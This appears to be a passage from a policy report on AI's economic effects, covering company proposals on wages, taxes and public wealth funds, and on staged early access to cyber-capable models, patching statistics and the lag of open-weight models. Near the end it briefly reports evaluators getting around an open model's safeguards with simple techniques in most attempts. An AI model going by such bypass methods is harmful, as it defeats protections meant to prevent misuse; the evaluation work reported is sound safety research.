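Anthropic cites US evidence suggesting that wage insurance gets more people into work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who can't find a job. If demand for human labour fell permanently, it could do harm by tying support more closely to employment when society needed to loosen that tie. Anthropic warns more generally that some of its early measures could have this effect, and it expects to phase some of them out if disruption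 becomes severe.

Many Americans get health insurance and a pension through their employer, so losing a job can mean losing both. OpenAI proposes portable benefits, which would let healthcare, retirement savings and training follow workers from job to job. This would be useful even if AI had little effect, since people change jobs for many reasons. The difficulty is funding contributions for people between jobs, which would require public money, savings or a charge on earlier employers.

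OpenAI also wants companies to share gains from AI with their staff, and suggests that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the shorter week would become permanent if productivity held up. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 raises hourly pay by 25 percent, and workers would have to produce 25 percent more per hour to keep weekly output the same. That may be realistic for a programmer with good AI tools, but it is much less so for a nurse on a ward, so hospitals would have to hire more nurses or close beds.

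As an alternative, Anthropic proposes a tax credit for companies that move workers into substantially different jobs. It concedes that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. A company might also collect the credit for staff it would have kept anyway.

### Moving taxes from labour to capital

AI could reduce the tax revenue needed to pay for these measures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI warned that as AI automates work, the government will collect less of the wage and payroll tax that supports programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid. Anthropic argues more generally that revenue falls when income moves from workers to owners of capital, because the United States taxes labour at substantially higher effective rates than capital.

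A simple example with invented tax rates shows how much revenue a government could lose when income shifts from labour to capital. An economy produces $100 of income, of which $53 goes to labour and $47 to capital. The government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, collecting $22.95. If labour's share falls to $43 and capital's rises to $57, the government collects $21.45, about 6.5 percent less from the same total income. The economy would have to grow by 7 percent to make up the difference. The government could instead raise the tax rate on capital to about 17.6 percent, but that would only restore the old revenue, with nothing extra for people who had lost their jobs.

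OpenAI's options include higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income and on sustained returns from AI, as well as taxes related to automated labour (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). OpenAI did not specify rates or how to collect the money, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Anthropic's options for the worst case include a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens.

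Automated labour is hard to tax because it is hard to identify. A company that buys accounting software may have replaced a bookkeeper, or it may never have been able to afford one. A levy on tokens avoids that question, but it falls equally on a firm that cuts staff and a clinic that uses AI to see more patients. It would also work against shared access by making AI more expensive for everyone. A tax on profits is better in this respect, but an AI company that spends everything on new data centres may report no profit for years while its customers are already cutting jobs.

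### A public wealth fund

Taxes on capital would let the government share the gains from AI after companies have made them, while a public wealth fund would make citizens part-owners. OpenAI proposes a fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the proposed fund.

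Sam Altman proposed a more specific measure before OpenAI published its paper. As Gardels describes it, companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares. If the firms covered were worth $20 trillion, the levy would raise $500 billion a year, or about $1,900 for each of 260 million adults. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has decided which firms the levy would cover or knows how their value would change.

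People would receive the full $1,900 as a dividend only if the fund sold all its new shares every year. If it instead keeps them and pays out 4 percent of its holdings annually, each adult gets about $77 in the first year. If the companies pay in newly issued shares and their combined value stays at $20 trillion, the fund owns about 22 percent of the companies after ten years and pays each adult roughly $690 a year, and it owns half after about 27 years.

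Even the full $1,900 would replace less than 4 percent of a $50,000 salary. A fund like this can share out some of the gains from AI, but for decades at least, it can't support people who have lost their jobs.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much faster approach. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs. Sanders puts the fund at $7 trillion, so a 4 percent payout would be worth about $1,080 per adult if all of it went to dividends. Existing shareholders would lose half their stake at once, which might deter people from investing in the next such industry.

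President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend such stakes and think critics overlook their civic benefits. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that ownership would give the government a reason to keep these companies from ever failing. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a form of insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

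These objections are especially serious for a government that also decides which models are safe to release. If blocking a dangerous model cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, citizens would lose $700 billion on paper, and the officials responsible would face complaints. A diversified fund with small holdings and independent managers would reduce this problem. OpenAI's version is closer to that than Sanders's, but diversification also gives citizens a smaller share of the gains from any AI boom.

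Anthropic would start with the investment accounts that the federal government already seeds for newborns. It would extend them first to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could draw on the accounts to retrain or relocate. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold stakes in AI companies, which would also create demand for Anthropic's own shares.

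Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. At a real return of 5 percent, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years but only $1,160 in three. It therefore proposes opening the accounts before the disruption is visible.

### The criticism and the companies' reply

OpenAI's plan drew most of the criticism. Soribel Feliz, the former Senate adviser who found few new ideas in it, told Fortune that the problem was the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to achieve them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that such large changes would not emerge without a political fight, and called the document "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

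Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's proposals are marketing copy. He notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with provisions for audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster similar to those it now recommends. He also thinks that OpenAI wants the public to pay for the industry's expansion through subsidised access and energy infrastructure, and that a wealth fund would make social programmes depend on the industry's success.

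The complaint about missing details is largely correct. OpenAI proposed thresholds without numbers, taxes without rates and a fund without a source of money. The complaint applies less to Anthropic, which gives unemployment levels and reviews evidence for many of its measures. But Anthropic also leaves out most of the payments and does not say how much it would contribute itself. Salvaggio's point about costs is only partly fair, since OpenAI also called for higher corporate taxes and said data centres should cover their own energy costs.

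OpenAI replies that it never meant to offer a finished plan. It called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", asked for comments and received more than 400. Altman told Axios that some of the ideas would be good and some bad. Anthropic similarly calls its framework "necessarily incomplete" and says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends.

Anthropic committed $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to fellowships for people early in their careers. The OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million. According to Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, part of that money will go towards better measurement and towards taxes or dividends that adjust to economic indicators. Together, these commitments come to about $2.30 per American adult. The total is large for research but would provide almost no income support, so the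 plans still depend on legislation.

Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only if AI caused enough disruption to scramble US political coalitions. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, because capital accounts and automatic triggers work best if Congress sets them up before the damage is obvious. The companies could help by lobbying for their own proposals. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed parts of OpenAI's document but noted that Greg Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that had campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

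## Whether a head start protects defenders

Anthropic's economic plan is meant to give workers and governments more time, and Project Glasswing is meant to do the same for people who defend computer systems, who usually count that time in weeks or months. A head start is the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers still lack. It helps only if defenders can finish something useful before it ends.

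### A race in which defenders have an extra step

Suppose a program contains an unknown flaw that an attacker and a defender would each need 30 days to find. The attacker would then need 10 days to build an attack. The defender would need 10 days to build a patch and another 20 to test it and get users to install it. Now suppose AI makes finding the flaw and building the attack or patch ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing or installation.

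| Days needed | Defender before AI | Defender with AI | Attacker before AI | Attacker with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Build a patch or an attack | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Test and install | 20 | 20 | none | none |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 40 | 4 |

If attackers get the AI 20 days after defenders do, both sides finish on day 24.

In this example, the attacker's lead is 20 days both with and without AI. The added harm comes from the number of flaws attacked. An attacker who works on one flaw at a time could finish about 9 attacks a year without AI and about 91 with it. If each attack leaves users exposed for 20 days, the total exposure across all attacks rises from about 180 days a year to more than 1,800.

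Defenders therefore gain most from a head start if they use it to fix many old flaws at once, and less if new code adds flaws as fast as they remove them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which is about attacks on AI systems themselves, treats the difference between a finite and a growing set of weaknesses as central. It also points out that old repairs must still work after later updates.

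A 20-day head start is slightly too short if attackers are already searching with older tools. By day 20 they would have done two-thirds of the search. With the new AI they would finish the search in one more day and build the attack in another, two days before the defender is done. The head start would have to last a little over 22 days for the defender to finish first.

Attackers can also learn from patches, because comparing the old and new versions of a program often reveals the flaw. Suppose testing takes 5 of the defender's last 20 days, so the patch goes out on day 9. An attacker who studies the patch with old tools has a working attack by day 19, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch by then is exposed.

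### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of race as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab has a new model and commits to keeping it from the attacker for a certain number of weeks, with zero weeks meaning a public release. It can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides. The defender and the attacker then compete week by week for 48 weeks over a few undiscovered flaws.

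Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can either find the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Every step except shipping can fail, with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has. Once a patch ships, another 11 percent of users install it each week, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this pace on the software industry's average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw.

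In each week that the attacker uses a working attack, the attacker gains *d*(1 − *c*) and the defender loses the same amount. Here *d* is the damage if nobody has the patch, and *c* is the share of users who have installed it. With *d* set at 1, an attack four weeks after the patch ships does 0.56 of damage, because 44 percent of users are safe. The defender also pays a small cost for every step it attempts. The lab's payoff is the defender's total result minus a cost for each week it withholds the model:

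*lab's payoff = defender's result − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld)*

For each possible delay, the lab reasons backwards from the last week to work out how the other two players would act, then picks the delay with the highest payoff.

The probabilities came from a version of the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert estimates. All five "experts" were the language model GPT-5.1, playing roles such as malware specialist and compliance officer. Each used the same benchmark results and developers' documentation to estimate how likely a given AI model was to complete each step in a week. For Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for building an attack, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing it.

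A step with a probability *p* of success each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Adding up the steps shows why the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the shared model is:

| Who has which model | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
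| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

When both sides upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender upgrades, it ships first. The results are similar in the full game. As both sides go from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender's result barely changes, from −13.8 to −13.2. If the attacker stays one model behind, the defender's result improves to −9.5.

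Attackers do not always benefit more from a shared model. In the GPT-4o row, the panel estimates that defenders with the model would have shipped a patch slightly sooner than attackers could build an attack, though users would still have needed weeks to install the patch. Attackers pulled ahead later, partly because Mythos Preview improved much more at building attacks than at writing patches.

For each of four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of probabilities from the range of the panel's estimates and solved the game for each set. Giving defenders the model first was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, with the highest figure for the upgrade to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade, the median head start was 12 weeks with one flaw, and the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws.

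These percentages reflect uncertainty about the AI models' abilities, not the chance that early access is the right policy. The true range is probably wider, since five roles played by one language model are likely to share its mistakes. Landolt and colleagues also had no public data on what a week of delay costs a lab, so they chose a figure. When they varied it for Mythos Preview, some head start remained best throughout the range they tried, but the best length varied a lot. They say that their model does not give a precise duration.

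The game also assumes that every defender gets the new model on the first day and that no attacker does. Real programmes admit a limited number of organisations, and an attacker may gain access through one of them. The game has only one lab, so no rival can end the head start early.

How fast the defender writes and tests patches affected the outcome more than anything the attacker could do. A lab or government that helped software makers test patches faster would therefore reduce the need for a long head start. Faster installation also helps, because attackers in the game stop working backwards from patches once about 45 percent of users install them each week.

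### Liability and the length of the head start

Defenders may also waste a head start. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) addresses this by combining early access with liability, which makes a defender pay for harm from a breach. For example, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A policymaker decides how long the bank has the AI to itself and how much liability the bank bears. Gans's policy results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small.

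Higher liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but it also makes the attacker hurry, because the attacker expects the flaws to disappear. The extra defence can then cost the bank more than the expected harm it prevents, so it can be best to hold the bank liable for only part of the harm.

A longer head start weakens this objection to full liability, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker can respond. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the AI during the head start. If they lose a lot by waiting, a short head start with partial liability may be better than a long one with full liability.

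The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it immediately, depending on the circumstances. An example with invented figures, not taken from Gans, shows what can affect the decision. Suppose immediate release would cause $100 million of expected harm, each month of exclusive use by the bank halves the remaining harm, and access is worth $10 million a month to everyone else.

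| Head start | Expected harm | Benefit lost by waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 1 month | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| 2 months | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| 3 months | $12.5 million | $30 million | $42.5 million |
| 4 months | $6.25 million | $40 million | $46.25 million |

A three-month head start is best in this example. If access were worth $60 million a month to everyone else, even the first month of waiting would cost more than it saved, so the lab should release the model immediately. If the model would be obsolete after four months, general access could never be worth more than $40 million, and the lab should withhold it. If weak liability led the bank to remove only 10 percent of the remaining harm each month, the first month of waiting would both save and cost $10 million, so a head start would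 have no net benefit.

Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, but the head start does not necessarily get longer. Similarly, in the 30-day example, the defender needs about 20 days whether AI makes the first two steps ten or a hundred times faster, because the slow step takes the same time in both cases.

Liability suits a bank, which has money and staff, much better than it suits the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. These volunteers mostly lack time, and the threat of damages might lead them to stop.

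### Flaws found and flaws patched

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

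Mozilla could fix Firefox itself. Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned on its own initiative:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
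| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 more serious flaws went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in total, including less serious ones, and maintainers had patched 97, or about 6 percent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

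In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not release in detail. Anthropic answered that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep a flaw secret for a few months, but the figures should become easier to check as patches arrive.

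In September they were still hard to check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings in total, of which fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard said 421. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.)

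Even the higher number is low, because by then the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. If all 421 fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched about a quarter of them. The real share is probably smaller, because some fixes must have been for later reports.

Some of the unpatched flaws may not matter much. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it shows that other people are finding the same flaws. Some of those people will be attackers, who could exploit a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

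Companies that own their code have done better. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. So access to the strongest model is not always what limits defenders. By June, Anthropic planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches to users.

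### What changed at the firms with early access

The most careful study of Glasswing so far, Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), compared 13 large US members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. Mosk counted the flaws each firm publicly disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026.

The members had an advantage in capability, although Schneier doubts it. The US government's CAISI used a test of how well models build working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

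After the launch, members' disclosures rose by about 36 per firm per month relative to those of the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 29. Flaws found by the members' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. The increase included severe flaws and ones that no automatic test can confirm, so the members were not simply publishing trivial bugs.

Vendors also took no longer than before to fix flaws. This seems to contradict the open-source figures, but Mosk could measure only flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed. Together, members disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious ones in its first weeks. There may therefore be a large backlog that the public record does not yet show.

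The effect on attackers is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of members' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change when Mosk compared members with other large firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month, counting attacks within three months of disclosure. The share can fall because firms disclose more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many. If 13 firms each disclose 29 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of the total, the share is 1.7 percent. If the firms disclose twice as many and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share is 0.9 percent.

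Mosk says this, and reads the fall in the share as suggestive. The extra disclosures apparently did not help attackers, though it was reasonable to fear they would. But he found no drop in the number of flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public, and early access should eventually produce one. The drop might come later, because attackers had probably developed most of the attacks they used between April and September before Glasswing began. His counts are also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

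As a side effect, Glasswing may have helped some firms outside the programme, because independent researchers apparently moved to their software to avoid competing with Mythos Preview. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. However, part of the 57 percent drop may continue an earlier trend.

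This does not prove that Mythos Preview caused the whole increase, because Anthropic chose the members, and they differ from Chinese router makers in many ways besides their access to the model. Members' disclosures rose only about 40 percent relative to those of 26 other large firms outside China, and the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker. That comparison covers the period before some of the 26 may have joined in June. Mosk's data also don't include whether users installed the vendors' fixes.

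### The attacks of autumn 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. If the head start worked, one might expect attacks to fall, or at least not to rise. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, often a tool called Artex. Developers had designed these tools for security teams to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

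Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with 303 in all of September (about 10 a day), according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures come from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The total for the previous fiscal year was 1,256. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the Japanese site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

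The Japanese numbers count all reports of unauthorised access, whether or not the attacker used AI. A single breach at a supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports, and Nippon.com later reported a surge in such breaches in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, warns that an increase in observed attacks could come from AI or from better detection. Detection is a plausible factor in Britain too, because the NCSC finds that the new attack tools are easy to spot.

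Even if AI caused most of the increase, that would not show that Glasswing failed, because attacks might have risen further without it and nobody can check whether they would have. The programme was also mainly about unknown flaws in important software, whereas the NCSC said none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new. An AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that went unnoticed for years, and a software maker such as Apple cannot fix that with a patch.

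This also explains an apparent contradiction in the NCSC's statements that month. On 3 November, officials said vendors were finding and fixing far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true if attackers mostly used AI to go through old weaknesses faster.

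The attacks show that early access does little for organisations that install patches late or neglect basic security. The NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the agency told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches addressing decades of neglected problems. Organisations that already struggle to install patches may fall further behind when more arrive.

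AI may eventually help with that step too, but more slowly. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital has to be sure its own agent will not crash it. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

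### Why biology is different

A head start helps defenders less in biology, mainly because a vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software patch does. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so AI that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December, and most of the world's population waited even longer for a dose.

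The head start in the earlier example becomes much longer with biological timescales. Suppose, again with invented figures, that designing a vaccine takes 100 days, and testing, producing and distributing it takes 630. An attacker needs 100 days to design a pathogen and 100 to make it. If AI makes both designs ten times faster, the defender needs 640 days and the attacker 110. The defender would then need a head start of 530 days, about a year and a half, compared with 20 days for the software flaw. With delays that long, staged access becomes hard to distinguish from withholding the model from the public.

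Defenders also have to know what to prepare for. A software company can search its own code for flaws and fix them, but nobody can remove the weaknesses of the human immune system, and a vaccine against one pathogen may not work against an altered version. In biology, a head start is therefore more useful for defences that work against many threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and cleaning indoor air. These defences take years to build and mostly depend on public money, so a few months of exclusive access to an AI model would make little difference.

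Defenders have one advantage in biology because the attacker's work also includes slow steps. A pathogen design is harmless until somebody obtains the materials and makes the pathogen in a laboratory. AI speeds up this physical work less than it speeds up writing code, and suppliers or the police may notice the work. Vetting users can therefore still be worthwhile in biology, since keeping good advice from an unskilled attacker may stop the project. But this works only while the attacker cannot get the same advice from another model.

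## How long a capability can be held back

Other developers eventually match any capability that one developer withholds. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner called this delay an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments should use it to build defences rather than try to make it last forever.

Toner, who works on AI policy, was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She objected, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, that it keeps getting cheaper to match a level of capability somebody has already reached. A government concerned only with the frontier can watch the few organisations able to afford the largest computing clusters, but keeping a fixed ability scarce, such as helping a novice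 attack a power grid, means watching more people every year. Bernardi and colleagues had similarly warned in 2024 that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil. That has not happened, yet the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

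Much of what Toner would do with the buffer requires no AI. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, plan for recovery after a large attack, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. They can also start this work before a dangerous capability exists if they can see it coming, so better forecasting lengthens the buffer. Limited restrictions also lengthen it by delaying wider access to the capability.

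She doesn't promise that this will be enough. Progress may be too fast, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not loss of control over AI systems.

### Measuring the lag

The buffer ends once an open-weight model has the capability, because nobody can restrict a capability that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight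 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag between closed and open models grows daily and drops when a better open model appears, so estimates depend on the date of measurement. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got four months. This method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

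These are measures of general ability. For hacking, the best public evidence is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On one network, which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

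The US testing body CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking skills, but one from December 2025 in overall ability. A measure of overall ability can therefore overstate how much time defenders have to prepare for hacking, the area that worries them most.

Other weaknesses in these comparisons make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the comparisons leave those out. A secret model adds to the buffer only if its developer warns people what is coming or lets defenders use it. AISI's tests probably make the lag look slightly longer than it is, because its staff made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

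The number of months by which a model trails is also a poor guide to how much harm it could do. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used it for economically valuable work. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026, and the paper describes it as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

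### The falling cost of a fixed capability

At first, only a well-funded developer can afford to match a new capability. If computing needs fall by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate Davidson and colleagues cited, a model that cost $140 million to train would cost about $47 million to match after one year, $16 million after two and $5 million after three. If computing needs instead fell sixfold each year, matching the model after three years would cost about $650,000.

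Once a developer publishes the weights, an attacker pays only to run the model. AISI compared the cost of running pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost 28 cents. The saving was smaller with the stronger GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

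Hardware still keeps some people out. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it needs 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer's graphics card has. But eight rented data-centre chips could run it for about $16 an hour, at the $2 rate used earlier. The delay is longer for people with only a home computer, though not by much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

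### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). According to Anthropic, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Adding the estimated lags to that date gives a range of forecasts for when anyone could download a similar model.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Open weights expected |
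|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict test | 7 August or 7 October 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. In Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. If they are right about GLM-5.3's abilities, the buffer lasted a little under five months.

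That may be slightly too short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counted from its launch, that means models from January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A firmer end point is 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, the preview's successor, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. With that end point, the buffer lasted just under seven months.

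A buffer of five to seven months fits AISI's mid-2026 estimate well and is longer than the 12-week head start that Landolt and colleagues found best for a single flaw. But it was too short for the open-source maintainers, who in September had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May. It would also leave most of the work undone in biology, where the earlier example required a head start of a year and a half.

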